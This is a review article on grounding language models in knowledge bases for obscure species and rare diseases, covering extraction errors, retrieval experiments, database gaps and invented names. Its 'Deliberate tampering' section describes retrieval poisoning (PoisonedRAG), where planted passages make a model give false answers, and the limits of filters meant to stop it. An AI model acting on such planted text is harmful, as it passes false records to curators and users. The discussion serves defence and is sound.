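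Here the model mostly put real values in the wrong column, whereas a model that answers from memory tends to invent plausible ones. It often confused the bracts, the small leaves around a daisy's flower head, with the whole structure they form. The error rate was 13.6% for traits of the flower head and its bracts, and 5.5% for colours.

However, the rate of invented values may be higher than 0.2%. Schmidt-Lebuhn and Knerr ran the same 109 descriptions through the model again and, judging by their counts, the second run filled 263 cells that the first had left blank. Yet they had found that only 32 of the first run's blanks should have had a value. Unless they missed some, at least 231 of the new values have no support in the text. Many could be sensible inferences, such as "no" for wings on a seed when the botanist didn't mention any, but a user of the table couldn't tell those from observations.

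A curator can guard against this by having the model quote the text that supports each value and having a program check that the quote appears in the description. This check would catch an invented leaf length, but not a real length entered in the wrong column.

A true value is still an extraction error if the source text doesn't support it. Caufield and colleagues gave a model an article whose title linked a class of blood pressure drugs to angio-oedema, a type of swelling. The model recorded that lisinopril, one drug in the class, causes angio-oedema. Other papers support that claim, but the title doesn't mention lisinopril. If a curator filed the claim with that title as its source, anyone who checked the citation would find no evidence for the claim there.

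Balhoff and Lapp tested newer models on a harder job, translating descriptions of vertebrate anatomy into ontology terms. They compared the models' annotations with ones that a group of experts had agreed on for 203 characters from seven studies. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI worked as agents, each with the original papers, four ontologies and the guide that human curators had used. A script flagged any identifier that didn't exist or didn't match its label, and the agents had to correct their work until it passed.

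The scoring gave partial credit for related terms. One measure divides the number of broader terms that two annotations share by the number that either has, so naming the whole tooth instead of its crown would still earn points. On nearly every measure, all five agents scored within the range of three trained human curators. With only three people, that range is wide, but three Claude models clearly beat two of the curators on three of the four measures. The curator with the most training still did best overall.

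At list prices, the two best models cost $0.26 and $0.43 per character, not including the cost of having anyone check their work. Balhoff and Lapp estimate that a human curator costs $7 to $54 per character, depending on how much reading the character requires.

The models may have seen the reference annotations in training, because the annotations have been public since 2018. The test also used versions of the ontologies to which the human curators had already added missing terms, so the agents never encountered a body part with no entry. For a little-studied group of beetles, a curator might have to add terms for parts of the leg before any model could record their colour. Two open models run on a laptop invented identifiers or stopped early, and neither finished the task.

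## How much does grounding improve results?

Researchers can measure how much a record helps by asking the same model the same questions with and without it. These experiments show large gains on obscure subjects, and small gains or losses on famous ones. Other researchers have measured the effect on later tasks, such as whether an image classifier improves after training on grounded descriptions. Those gains are smaller, and only part of them seems to come from more accurate facts.

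### The same questions with and without a record

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, used the questions that *When Not to Trust Language Models* had made from Wikidata triples. Four older models answered first from memory and then with Wikipedia passages in the prompt. Three search programs took turns at choosing the passages. BM25 matches words, Contriever compares numerical representations of meaning, and RPDR is a version of Contriever with extra training on questions about obscure entities. The table gives the share of GPT-3.5's answers that matched the expected answer exactly:

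| Frequency of the entity | From memory | With BM25 | With Contriever | With RPDR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 100 | 22.7% | 30.5% | 29.7% | 41.4% |
| 100 to 10,000 | 36.4% | 31.8% | 41.5% | 42.9% |
| More than 10,000 | 50.3% | 42.6% | 52.7% | 52.1% |

With the best search program for each group, the gain was 18.7 points for the rarest entities and 2.4 for the most common. BM25 made GPT-3.5 worse on the common ones, presumably because the passages it found were often less reliable than the model's memory.

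Retrieving the answer also didn't guarantee that the model would give it. RPDR's top ten passages included the expected answer for 74.5% of the questions about the rarest entities, but GPT-3.5 gave that answer only 41.4% of the time. Some of the gap may come from strict scoring, which would reject "novel" if the expected answer was "fiction", and some may come from passages that ranked too low to be included in the prompt.

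Today's models recall more than GPT-3.5 did, so they probably gain less from a search on moderately obscure subjects. But the pattern still appears in newer work. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about photographs. Its developers added about 140 million passages made from Wikidata triples and had the program query Google's Knowledge Graph about unfamiliar names. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 52.7% for less popular entities and from 70.1% to 71.4% for popular ones. The paper describes this as closing 55% of the gap between the two groups, but by its own figures the gap shrank by about a quarter, from 25.2 points to 18.7. The developers tested both additions together, so the experiment doesn't isolate Wikidata's contribution.

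Pengpun and colleagues found a similar pattern in entity linking, where letting a small reasoning model search Wikipedia improved its accuracy by 3.8% overall and by 18.8% for entities with sparse Wikidata entries. Reasoning without searching had no significant effect on rare entities, which fits the evidence that reasoning can't supply facts a model never learned.

Results also depend on how the model reads the knowledge base. In *Wikidata Search Traces*, Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues (2026) gave two recent models the same 13 functions for exploring a copy of Wikidata, through two different interfaces. In the first, every result went into the model's conversation, and a single step from a well-connected entity could return thousands of facts. In the second, the model wrote Python code to store the results and pick out what it needed. gpt-6-luna answered 49 of 100 questions correctly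 with the first interface and 61 with the second. Qwen3.8-27B answered 60 with the first and 74 with the second.

Most of the improvement was on the 50 questions that required several linked steps, such as identifying a race from a description of its venue. On the other 50, which concerned a single entity, gpt-6-luna went from 40 correct to 42 and Qwen from 40 to 46. A curator who wants one attribute of one species therefore has less to gain from a sophisticated interface. Chenene and colleagues didn't report how many questions the models could answer from memory, so their results don't measure the benefit of having Wikidata at all.

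### Better answers or fewer answers?

A grounded system can raise its accuracy just by answering less often. This seems to explain much of the result in *Taxonomic Reasoning for Rare Arthropods* (Lesperance, Ratnasingham and Taylor, 2025), which tested whether published descriptions could help a model identify insects, spiders and their relatives.

The system first has GPT-4o write a detailed description of a photograph. A program then searches Wikipedia and Wikispecies articles about animals for similar text and gives GPT-4o the best matches along with the description. GPT-4o names the animal's order, family, genus and species, stopping when the evidence doesn't support a more specific name. On 951 photographs of 32 threatened species, the system was right 51.2% of the time when it named a species. GPT-4o working directly from the photograph was right 15.7% of the time.

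But the grounded system named a species for only 43 photographs, and GPT-4o alone did so for 159. Multiplying the attempts by the accuracies gives a rough count of right and wrong answers (only rough, because the published accuracies are averages over groups of animals):

| Level | With retrieval: right | With retrieval: wrong | Photograph only: right | Photograph only: wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
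| Family | 389 | 30 | 741 | 108 |
| Genus | 75 | 14 | 245 | 214 |
| Species | 22 | 21 | 25 | 134 |

At the species level, the grounded system avoided more than 100 wrong names and lost only about three right ones, which is clearly better for anyone compiling records. At the genus level, it avoided about 200 wrong names but lost 170 right ones, so whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong name does.

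The comparison also changes both the input and the use of retrieval, since GPT-4o without retrieval saw the photograph and the grounded system had only a written description of it. Lesperance and colleagues separated the two effects in a smaller test on 240 photographs, where they also ran GPT-4o on the descriptions without any retrieved text. At the family level, this version made 61 attempts and got 54.1% right (about 33 families), while the version with retrieval made 35 attempts and got 65.7% right (about 23). GPT-4o named about 179 families correctly from the photographs, so converting the photographs to descriptions lost far more information than the retrieved articles restored.

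### ARMADA: values for editing pictures

ARMADA, the system behind the sea star example, uses attribute values to make training pictures. Jin and colleagues tested it on 246 mammal species from the photo collection iNaturalist, with 30 training pictures and 15 test pictures per species. They trained CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to pick the right species name.

ARMADA normally takes the attribute values for a named species from its knowledge base and uses GPT-4 only for details such as the background. After editing, a program measures how similar each new picture is to the original and keeps only the pictures in a middle range of similarity, because a near copy adds little to the classifier's training and a badly distorted picture can mislead it.

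To isolate the effect of the knowledge base, Jin and colleagues also ran the method with GPT-4 supplying every value:

| Added training pictures | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.339 |
| Random crops, rotations and similar changes | 0.359 |
| Edits with values from GPT-4 only | 0.364 |
| Edits with values from the knowledge base and GPT-4 | 0.389 |

Ungrounded values therefore gave half of the total gain. They were hardly better than random crops, which use no facts. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to GPT-4's hallucinations about rare or easily confused species.

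The experiment doesn't establish that cause, because it didn't measure how many of GPT-4's values for the mammals were false. Removing the knowledge base may also have removed the pictures in which ARMADA swaps one species for a similar one, and a classifier could well benefit from training on lookalikes even if every colour GPT-4 suggested was correct.

Other choices changed the score at least as much. When Jin and colleagues sorted the edited pictures into four groups by similarity to the originals and trained on each group separately, F1 ranged from 0.364 to 0.389, the same difference attributed to the knowledge base. The number of edited pictures had a larger effect. F1 was 0.389 with as many edited pictures as originals, 0.360 with twice as many and 0.328 with three times as many, which is worse than adding none. Jin and colleagues published one score per setting and no repeated runs,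 so it is unclear how much the scores vary by chance.

Their audit also doesn't show whether the grounded values were better, because it covered only the extracted attributes and GPT-4's substitutions. (The paper gives an error rate of 2.7% for the substitutions, but one error in 73 is 1.4%.) They didn't audit the substitutions from the knowledge base, reasoning that a program picking from a list of possible values can't add errors. But the program can still pass on errors already in the list or use the list for the wrong species. The paper describes the error rate for entity linking as low but gives no figure.

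### A second test of ARMADA

Six of ARMADA's seven authors later worked on a rival method, CoDA, and used ARMADA as a comparison. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Visual Data Augmentation*, tested both methods on 64 animal species that biologists had only recently described. They chose new species so that the model, LLaVA-1.6, could not have learned about them in training. They also used a set of iNaturalist species that the model had failed to recognise. The model received five real photographs of each species, plus one, three or five artificial ones:

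| Added pictures | Accuracy on new species | Accuracy on iNaturalist species |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Cropped photographs | 59.5–60.4% | 58.8–62.2% |
| Flipped photographs | 60.1–62.9% | 61.0–62.3% |
| ARMADA | 60.2–61.2% | 60.1–61.1% |
| CoDA | 69.2–73.0% | 62.6–67.8% |

ARMADA didn't help with the new species. It helped a great deal with the iNaturalist species, but no more than flipping the photographs did. One reason is that Wikidata lacked some of the facts. *Phyllobates samperi*, a newly described frog, has conspicuous orange stripes that Wikidata didn't record, so the frogs in ARMADA's edited images had none. Wikidata did record the black spots, but not that they are on the legs.

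CoDA doesn't use a knowledge base, because Zhou and colleagues judged that the benefits did not justify the added complexity. It has GPT-4o mini list features that distinguish a species from the one the classifier confuses it with, drawing on both its training and a photograph. It keeps only the features that match real pictures of the species better than pictures of its lookalike, then generates new pictures from them. Photographs thus replace knowledge base records as the check on features, which makes sense for a species that nobody has written much about.

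However, CoDA can also list the distinguishing features in the prompt when the classifier is tested. Zhou and colleagues credit part of its lead to this, so the lead doesn't measure how much better its pictures are.

### BioCAP: descriptions from Wikipedia

Collections of species photographs usually come with names but no descriptions. *BIOCAP* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write a caption for each of about 10 million photographs, then trained a CLIP model, BioCAP, on the names and captions together. Across ten sets of test pictures, BioCAP identified an average of 46.4% of species correctly, compared with 37.6% for a model trained on names alone.

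That 8.8-point gain is the effect of adding captions, not of grounding them. To find out which captions help, Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained smaller versions on about a tenth of the data. They tried captions from a plain request to describe the picture, and from a prompt that asked for visible traits such as colour, shape and pattern. They then added examples of good captions for the same broad class of organism, and finally a description of the species from Wikipedia. The retrieval column gives the share of test pictures for which the right written description was among the model's top ten choices:

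| Captions used in training | Species classification | Retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.2% | 30.5% |
| A sentence from Wikipedia, with no captioning model | 30.0% | 47.2% |
| Plain prompt | 27.0% | 26.7% |
| Trait-focused prompt | 30.8% | 44.6% |
| Trait-focused prompt and examples | 31.8% | 47.5% |
| Trait-focused prompt, examples and Wikipedia | 33.8% | 54.7% |

The classifier did worse with plain captions than with no captions. The captions were often vague or wrong, and one described an orchid's insect-like flower as a tiny bug on a stick. Asking for traits reversed the loss without using any outside facts, and improved classification by 3.8 points.

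The last two rows differ only in the Wikipedia text, which added 2.0 points for classification and 7.2 for retrieval. The classification gain is probably real, since a repeat of the full method with a new set of examples scored 33.6%, only 0.2 points lower. But the size of the captioning model mattered at least as much for classification, since a model about a fifth as large scored 31.7% with Wikipedia text, almost the same as the larger model without it.

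Using Wikipedia sentences directly as captions didn't help classification. A true statement about a species may not fit a particular photograph, for instance if it describes the male's plumage and the picture shows a female. The captioning model can leave out details that aren't visible in the photograph.

### Did the captions contain better facts?

BioCAP prompted the captioning model to use the Wikipedia text only for correct terminology and not to add traits that weren't visible. Some of the gain may therefore come from better terminology. A caption with "ear-coverts" instead of "white patch" is closer to the expert descriptions in the retrieval test without being more accurate.

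Another experiment also suggests that correct facts about each species explain only part of the benefit. Zhang, Ma and colleagues divided the species by whether they had a Wikipedia description, and varied which ones had captions in training:

| Species with captions in training | Accuracy on species with a description | Accuracy on species without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.8% | 43.5% |
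| Only those with a description | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| All | 45.3% | 48.8% |

Captions for the described species helped just as much with the undescribed ones. Adding captions for the undescribed species, which the captioning model wrote without Wikipedia text, raised accuracy on the *described* species by another 6.7 points. The classifier probably learned something more general from these added captions, such as what banded legs or tubular flowers look like, since they can't have supplied Wikipedia facts about the described species.

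Training on better captions also made little difference to accuracy once the classifier had five labelled photographs of each test species.

Wikipedia's coverage limits what this kind of grounding can do. After discarding non-visual text, such as habitat and behaviour, Zhang, Ma and colleagues had visual descriptions for 131,869 of about 447,000 taxa, or 29.5%. Popular species have more pictures, so species-level entries covered 52.3% of the photographs. For the remaining species, the captioning model received only the picture, the name and the examples.

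If a species' own page had no visual details, the program used the page for its genus. Genus pages supplied 12,761 of the 122,243 species-level descriptions. Zhang, Ma and colleagues defend this on the grounds that species in a genus usually share most of their distinguishing features. But the few that differ separate a species from its relatives. If the genus page describes brown beetles and the photograph shows a dark green one in poor light, the text could push the caption towards "brown". The caption would again be a guess based on the group, but it would appear to have a reliable source. The instruction to describe only visible traits should prevent many such errors, but nobody has measured how many remain.

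People did prefer the grounded captions. Sixteen raters, one of them an ecologist and the rest computer science students, compared three captions for each of 200 pictures:

| Question | Plain prompt | Trait-focused prompt | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which best matches what is visible? | 5.7% | 11.9% | 82.4% |
| Which best gives distinctive traits? | 10.3% | 8.9% | 80.8% |
| Which best covers the main features? | 5.1% | 7.6% | 87.3% |
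| Which is clearest and most precise? | 5.1% | 5.7% | 89.2% |

These figures are shares of votes, so 82.4% doesn't mean that 82.4% of the captions were accurate. The best of three captions can still contain a mistake, and one published caption from the full method, describing a grass, ends with a stray file name. The raters also judged captions against the picture and didn't check whether the traits were typical of the species. Because the full method included both the examples and the Wikipedia text, the votes don't show which of the two led raters to prefer its captions.

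Checking values against a written source has the same limitation. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, had a model extract 5.5 million trait values for about 410,000 species, most with a supporting quote from an encyclopedia. In a sample of 100 values, the quotes supported all 100. But another language model had written the encyclopedia, so a leg colour hallucinated in an article would pass the check as easily as a true one. Wang doesn't claim that the values are correct, and no curator had reviewed any of them before publication.

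Even the extraction, despite its perfect score, varied between model versions. The database holds values from more than one version of the extraction model for 2,064 combinations of species and trait, and the values differ in 26.5% of them. Some of these differences may only be in wording, but a curator would have to read the values and the article to find out.

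## What if the knowledge base is silent, wrong or tampered with?

A knowledge base often has no value for an obscure species, so a program that checks a model's answers against it will find many blanks. The program can treat a blank as a "no", as unknown, or as a reason to look elsewhere. A recorded value can also be unreliable because it belongs to another species, is out of date, or comes from text that a language model invented.

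### How much is missing

A knowledge base's coverage depends heavily on the attribute. *Patterns and drivers of knowledge gaps in global databases of mammal traits* (Llorente‐Culebras, Correia and Menegotto, 2026) examined seven databases covering 5,706 land mammals. More than 97% of the species had a recorded habitat, diet and body mass, but fewer than 17% had values for traits such as hibernation or reproduction. Entries tended to be emptiest for recently described species, species with small ranges far from large cities, and species with few published papers.

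Mammals are well studied, but trait data for many plants are missing. Grenié (2025), in *Gaps in Global Alien Plant Trait Data and How to Fill Them*, combined four large databases into a table of 2,764 traits for 14,539 plants that have spread outside their native range. Only 1.5% of the cells had a value. Most of those traits are measured in very few species, so the gaps are smaller for commonly measured traits. Still, only ten traits had values for more than half of the plants.

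For colour, the best figures come from Katori and Oguro (2026), in *Mining buried plant trait data from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF)*. They counted the plants with a usable value in four standard databases, then searched the free-text notes that collectors and observers had attached to GBIF's plant records:

| Trait | Coverage in four databases | Coverage with GBIF notes added | Agreement between GBIF notes and each database |
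| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifespan (annual or perennial) | 54% | 64% | 95–99% |
| Growth form (herb or woody) | 57% | 68% | 91–95% |
| Flower colour | 6% | 33% | 56–73% |
| Maximum height | 15% | 40% | typically differ by a factor of 1.7–1.9 |

The notes supplied a flower colour for 99,101 species that had none in the other databases, so a blank in a trait database may mean only that nobody has copied the value there. The 33% also leaves out plants whose records all list several colours, because Katori and Oguro used only single-colour records for their species table.

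Coverage is harder to measure in general-purpose sources. Wikipedia lacked visual descriptions for most of the taxa in BioCAP's training data. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025) reviewed research on missing content in Wikidata and concluded that the scale and causes of the gaps are still poorly understood.

### What a blank means

A closed-world reading treats a statement missing from the knowledge base as false, while an open-world reading treats it as unknown. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) compares the two using an invented entry for the physicist Marie Curie that lists only Polish citizenship. If someone asks whether Curie was an Australian citizen, a closed-world program returns "no" and an open-world program returns "unknown". The "no" is correct, but the closed-world program would also return "no" for French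 citizenship, which Curie did hold.

A closed-world reading, which treats missing facts as false, suits a company's payroll, where anyone not listed isn't an employee. An open-world reading, which treats missing facts as unknown, is safer for obscure species, but a program that uses it everywhere can't reject any claim unless the knowledge base also records what is false.

Some programs therefore treat parts of the knowledge base as complete and the rest as possibly incomplete. A common rule, the partial completeness assumption, is that if an entry lists at least one value for an attribute, it lists them all. This works for birthplaces, since a person has only one, but it fails for the sea star's colour, because a program would rule out every other colour if the entry listed only "blue".

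Other clues can suggest that a knowledge base's information is complete, such as a list staying the same over several editions or a person having a long Wikipedia article. Razniewski and colleagues describe experiments on Wikidata and another knowledge base, YAGO, in which programs learned to combine such clues to predict which lists were complete. The predictions had F1 scores of 90–100% for nine of ten attributes, all except spouses. But an obscure beetle has no long article, and if nobody edits its entry, a lack of changes is no evidence that the entry is complete.

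A curator can avoid the guesswork by recording that a list is complete, or how many values it should have. If Curie received 37 awards and the entry lists two, the entry's recall is 2/37, or about 5%. If a species' formal description mentions three colour forms and the database lists one, the program can calculate that two are missing, even if it can't identify them.

Whole species can be missing as well. Razniewski and colleagues describe an estimate for openly edited knowledge bases that uses the same idea as Turing's method of counting things seen once:

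estimated total = *D* ÷ (1 − *f*₁/*n*)

A group's true size can be estimated as *D* ÷ (1 − *f*₁/*n*), where *D* is the number of members already in the knowledge base, *n* is the number that people edited during some period, and *f*₁ is the number edited exactly once. Suppose a knowledge base has 600 beetle species from one family, and last year people edited 200 of them, 50 only once. The estimate is 600 ÷ 0.75 = 800, so about 200 species are missing. The formula treats each edit as a random draw from all the species in the family, including the missing ones, but real editors work on the species they know. On Wikidata, estimates of this kind approached the true number for five of the eight groups tested.

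### The signs of 10,892 rare diseases

*A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (Groza, Marcello and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of what models add to an incomplete record. It used Orphanet, a European database that names 10,892 rare diseases but lists signs for only 4,281 of them (39%).

Groza and colleagues gave six models each disease's name and synonyms and asked for its main signs and the genes that cause it. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. A program matched the signs to terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, and three small models had to agree on every match. In a manual check of 500 diseases, 2.5% of the matches were wrong.

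The researchers compared each model's list with the curated one using the Jaccard index, which is the number of signs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose the database lists 15 signs and a model names ten, five of which match. Together the lists contain 20 different signs, so the index is 5/20 = 0.25. The median was below 0.10 for all six models, which would mean at most two matches for lists of these lengths.

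The index counts even a slightly broader term for the same sign as a miss. On a measure that gave credit for related terms, where identical lists score 1, the median was about 0.55 for the two commercial models and 0.40 for the open ones. Some of that credit went to vague answers, because the smaller models favoured very general signs such as "intellectual disability", which are related to many others.

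The models did better on genes. Claude recovered 64% of the recorded genes, GPT-4o 61% and the open models 35–50%. (Groza and colleagues call these medians, but they note that a disease typically has one gene, in which case recall can only be 0 or 1, so the figures may be averages.) Signs are probably harder to learn and to match because doctors describe the same sign in many different words, whereas a gene has a standard symbol. The models also named many genes that weren't in the record.

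Even inaccurate lists were useful for diagnosis. Groza and colleagues took a program that ranks diseases by how well they fit a patient's signs, replaced its curated data with each model's lists, and ran it on more than 8,000 patient records. The models' lists produced worse rankings than the Human Phenotype Ontology annotations, but Claude's did as well as Orphanet's. When the researchers asked the models for a diagnosis directly, the models rarely placed the right disease in the top ten for more than 10% of patients.

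### Were the unlisted signs false?

A closed-world score would count every sign missing from the record as a hallucination. Groza and colleagues first checked how many of these signs were real by having the three small models search PubMed abstracts for evidence. For the typical disease, the models found no evidence for any of them. But abstracts often leave out signs that the full case report describes, and a sign counted as supported only if all three models agreed.

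Groza and colleagues then reviewed by hand 130 signs that GPT-4o and Claude had proposed for genetic diseases. Each sign belonged to a part of the body, such as the digestive system, for which Orphanet listed nothing under that disease. More than two thirds of these apparent hallucinations had some support: 42.3% had published evidence, and 27.0% were already in OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders. The remaining 30.7% were invalid.

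With only 130 signs, the true invalid share could plausibly be from 23% to 39%. The sample also covers only genetic diseases and the two strongest models. Groza and colleagues chose body systems missing from Orphanet because they expected more hallucinations there, so other unlisted signs might be more accurate. But they present the review as support for trusting signs that both models propose, and if the sample consists mainly of such signs, it would make a single model look more accurate than it is.

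The categories are not clear-cut either. Some of the "invalid" signs were real but secondary, such as breathing trouble in a child whose disease mainly affects the brain and eyes. If the published evidence is a single case report, the patient may have had the sign for an unrelated reason.

Checking OMIM would have settled 35 of the 130 signs. Of the remaining 95, 55 (58%) had published evidence. Deleting all 95 would lose those 55, while accepting them all would include 40 without published evidence, so Groza and colleagues propose a "second-class" category for values that nobody has yet confirmed. A diagnostic program could use these provisional signs to suggest further tests without presenting them as established. Orphanet already does something similar for genes that researchers suspect but haven't shown to cause a disease.

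Deleting every value that lacks a source would be simpler, but it would also remove true values. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes a test in which researchers deleted facts from a knowledge base, had several systems restore them, and scored separately whether each restored fact was correct and whether a source passage supported it. The separate scores identify correct facts with no supporting passage, which belong in a provisional category too.

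### Does prevalence matter?

Groza and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a disease's prevalence and how closely a model's list matched Orphanet's. The lists for some extremely rare diseases matched as well as those for much more common ones, such as tuberous sclerosis. They conclude that models' answers don't simply reflect how often a disease appears on the web.

The result doesn't support that conclusion, because prevalence is a poor guide to how much people have written about a disease. Every disease in the test was also rare, and a correlation is harder to detect over a narrow range of prevalence. They also found that the models' lists matched better for diseases in both Orphanet and the Human Phenotype Ontology annotations than for diseases only in Orphanet, which suggests that documentation does matter. Counting the publications on each disease would be a better test.

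### Values from the wrong species

A program that corrects misspelled names can also change a correctly spelled name into that of another species. Menegotto, Ronquillo and colleagues (2026), in *How similar are species names*, compared about 230,000 accepted names of marine species and counted the fewest edits needed to turn each into another accepted name. An edit adds, removes or replaces a letter, or swaps two neighbouring letters.

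| Edits allowed | Names within reach of another species | Names still at risk after standard filters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,026 (0.45%) | 1,026 |
| 2 | 8,063 (3.5%) | 4,070 |
| 3 | 28,564 (12.4%) | 9,060 |

Programs won't necessarily get all of these at-risk names wrong, because one that looks for an exact match first will correctly link a properly spelled name if the database has it. The risk is greatest when the species is missing, because the closest name then belongs to something else. *Ten rules for robust taxonomy in ecological datasets* gives the example of *Myrcia grandifolia* and *Myrcia grandiflora*, whose names are two edits apart. If a database has only one of them, a search that tolerates misspellings can return the wrong plant's traits instead of a blank.

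In about four fifths of the close pairs, the two species share a genus. Their traits are often similar, so the mistake is hard to spot. It matters most for the traits that differ between them. Menegotto and colleagues recommend checking both the author of the name and the wider group to which the species belongs. The wider group can't separate two species in the same genus, but it helps with names such as *Io*, which, as *NCBITaxonomy.jl* notes, is the name of both a plant genus and a mollusc genus.

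Names also change after a curator records a value, so an entry should keep the name and author its source used, along with the date. If taxonomists later split the species, a curator can find the records to recheck.

Extraction adds errors of its own. A program that searches field notes for "annual" will find "annual rainfall" and may record a tree as a plant that lives for one year. Katori and Oguro removed such phrases and kept revising their word lists until fewer than 1% of a sample of records contained an extraction error.

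Yet their flower colours matched those in other databases for only 56–73% of species. Careful extraction can't settle which colour to record when a flower varies or when one botanist calls it pink and another purple. Katori and Oguro also used eleven categories for colour but only two for lifespan. A disagreement between two sources about colour is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than one about lifespan, and a curator who finds two colours for a species should consider recording both.

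### Invented names that come back as evidence

Botanists at the Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh came across people discussing seeds of a new poppy called *Meconopsis jiajinshanensis*, a species that does not exist. A Chinese website had given the plant's correct scientific name, but Google's translation software had turned its Chinese common name into something that looked like Latin, and people had started using the false name.

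Botanists who help run a list of the world's plants call invented plant names "zombie names" because they keep coming back after somebody has shown them to be false. Anyone writing a full account of a plant group must track down every name in the literature, so each invented name takes up specialists' time. An invented name could also end up in an environmental assessment or on a shipping document.

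To see how readily a chatbot would produce false scientific names, researchers gave an early version of ChatGPT the English names of 30 British plants and asked for the scientific ones. It made up more than half, even after being told not to. For "Beacons Hawkweed", it gave *Hieracium beaconsense*, a name that has never existed. For "Wide-stalked Dandelion", it gave *Taraxacum platycarpum*, which is a real species from Japan and Korea. This was an informal test of a model that is now very old, and current models would probably do much better.

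The dandelion name is the more dangerous error. A program that looks up *Hieracium beaconsense* finds nothing and can stop, but one that looks up *Taraxacum platycarpum* finds a real entry and may fill in the traits of a plant from another continent. The program therefore has to check both that a name exists and that it belongs to the plant in question.

The botanists keep zombie names in their database so they can recognise them next time and warn anyone who searches for them. They also argue for an official global register of scientific names, which taxonomists have long resisted. If the register were complete, a program could safely use a closed-world reading and reject any name not on it.

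Researchers deliberately spread an invented disease in a similar way. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and colleagues made up an eyelid condition called bixonimania. In early 2024 they posted two blog articles and two research reports about it, at least one of which stated that the whole paper was made up. By April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the condition as real, and some scientists later cited the reports.

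A program that counts sources should trace each claim to its origin and count only the origins. Otherwise, for bixonimania, it would count two blog articles, two reports and the papers that cited them as separate sources, although they all go back to one team.

Correcting errors is harder when a language model writes the reference work. One such work is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia launched by xAI in October 2025, whose articles a language model writes and maintains. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT found to be sourcing data from AI-generated content* describes tests by The Guardian in which GPT-5.2 sometimes cited Grokipedia on less common topics. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) found that the site had stopped reviewing edits without notice. Readers who suggested corrections after that had no reason to expect them to appear.

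Greenbaum (2026), in *Scientific slop*, warns of the same problem in genetics. If a model invents a link between a gene variant and a disease, the greatest danger comes when the link enters a database and users treat it as established. It can then spread to other datasets and the training text of later models, and by then nobody can tell where it came from. Greenbaum proposes tracking each claim's origin within the databases and making it possible to retract a claim throughout the system. The article is an argument about risks and doesn't measure how often this happens.

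Sutherland, Burgess and colleagues (2026), in *Nine changes needed to deliver a radical transformation in biodiversity measurement*, also call for protected databases of trusted information. Labels help only if they separate good values from doubtful ones. In Wang's trait database, for example, 82% of the values are labelled "high confidence", although no curator has checked any of them.

### Deliberate tampering

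Some people may want a wrong value in the record, for example to make a protected species look common or a product look safe. If a model answers from a searchable collection of documents, they can make it give the wrong value by adding text to the collection, without access to the model itself.

In an experiment called PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues planted passages that gave a false answer to a particular question and were written so that a search for that question would find them. According to *TRIS* (2026), five such passages per question were enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time. Obscure concepts are probably easier targets than famous ones, because a rare beetle may have one genuine passage or none to compete with the planted ones, while a well-known species may have hundreds.

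*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes defences at several points in the process. Some control where the documents come from, and others remove suspicious passages after the search but before the model reads them. *TRIS* proposes several layers of filtering. But *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that planted passages can be fluent, relevant and plausible, so a filter that examines only the text relies on something the attacker controls.

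A filter can also rank passages well by how suspicious they are but decide badly which to remove, the distinction behind the title of *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026). Suppose a collection of a million passages includes 50 planted ones, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the genuine ones. It removes 45 planted passages and about 10,000 genuine ones. The loss hardly matters for a famous species, but the filter may have removed the only description of a rare beetle.

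Checking whether passages agree is weak protection for the same beetle, since five planted passages would outnumber one genuine description. A more promising approach is for a curator to accept values only from named publications, which an outsider can't easily alter.

In a structured knowledge base, changing one field may be enough to produce a wrong answer, because there is no competing passage. The change is easier to find and undo if the knowledge base records who changed what and when. A program can use a dated copy that curators have reviewed, and hold back later changes until somebody has checked them. It should also require a second source for attributes where an error could injure someone, such as a microbe's biosafety level.

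### When the record contradicts the model

The model may give the value it learned in training even when a program has put the right value from the knowledge base in the prompt. If the value in the prompt is false, the model may also give that instead of a correct one it learned.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) collects results that seem to disagree. In a 2021 experiment, Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with a different name, and models still gave their memorised answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages written to support a different answer, and the models followed them 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. A swapped name may clash with the rest of a passage written for the original answer.

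Recent models can be easy to mislead too, and a model that readily follows correct records will also follow corrupted ones. *Three Regimes* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly on tasks that called for its own knowledge. Its accuracy fell to 33.7% when the prompt included highly plausible information that contradicted that knowledge.

Facts that change over time or are disputed cause the opposite problem. Training text contains conflicting versions of them, and *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) suggests that models are less likely to change their answers to match supplied text for these facts than for stable ones. A fact's changeability predicted this resistance better than its popularity did. Conservation status can change, so a program should copy it from the record straight into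 the answer instead of relying on the model to do so.

Developers can't yet rely on adjusting the model instead. Researchers have found attention heads, small components inside a model, that steer its answers towards either the prompt or the model's memory. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues in which these heads switched roles when the degree of conflict between prompt and memory changed slightly, so altering one head may not reliably make a model follow the record.

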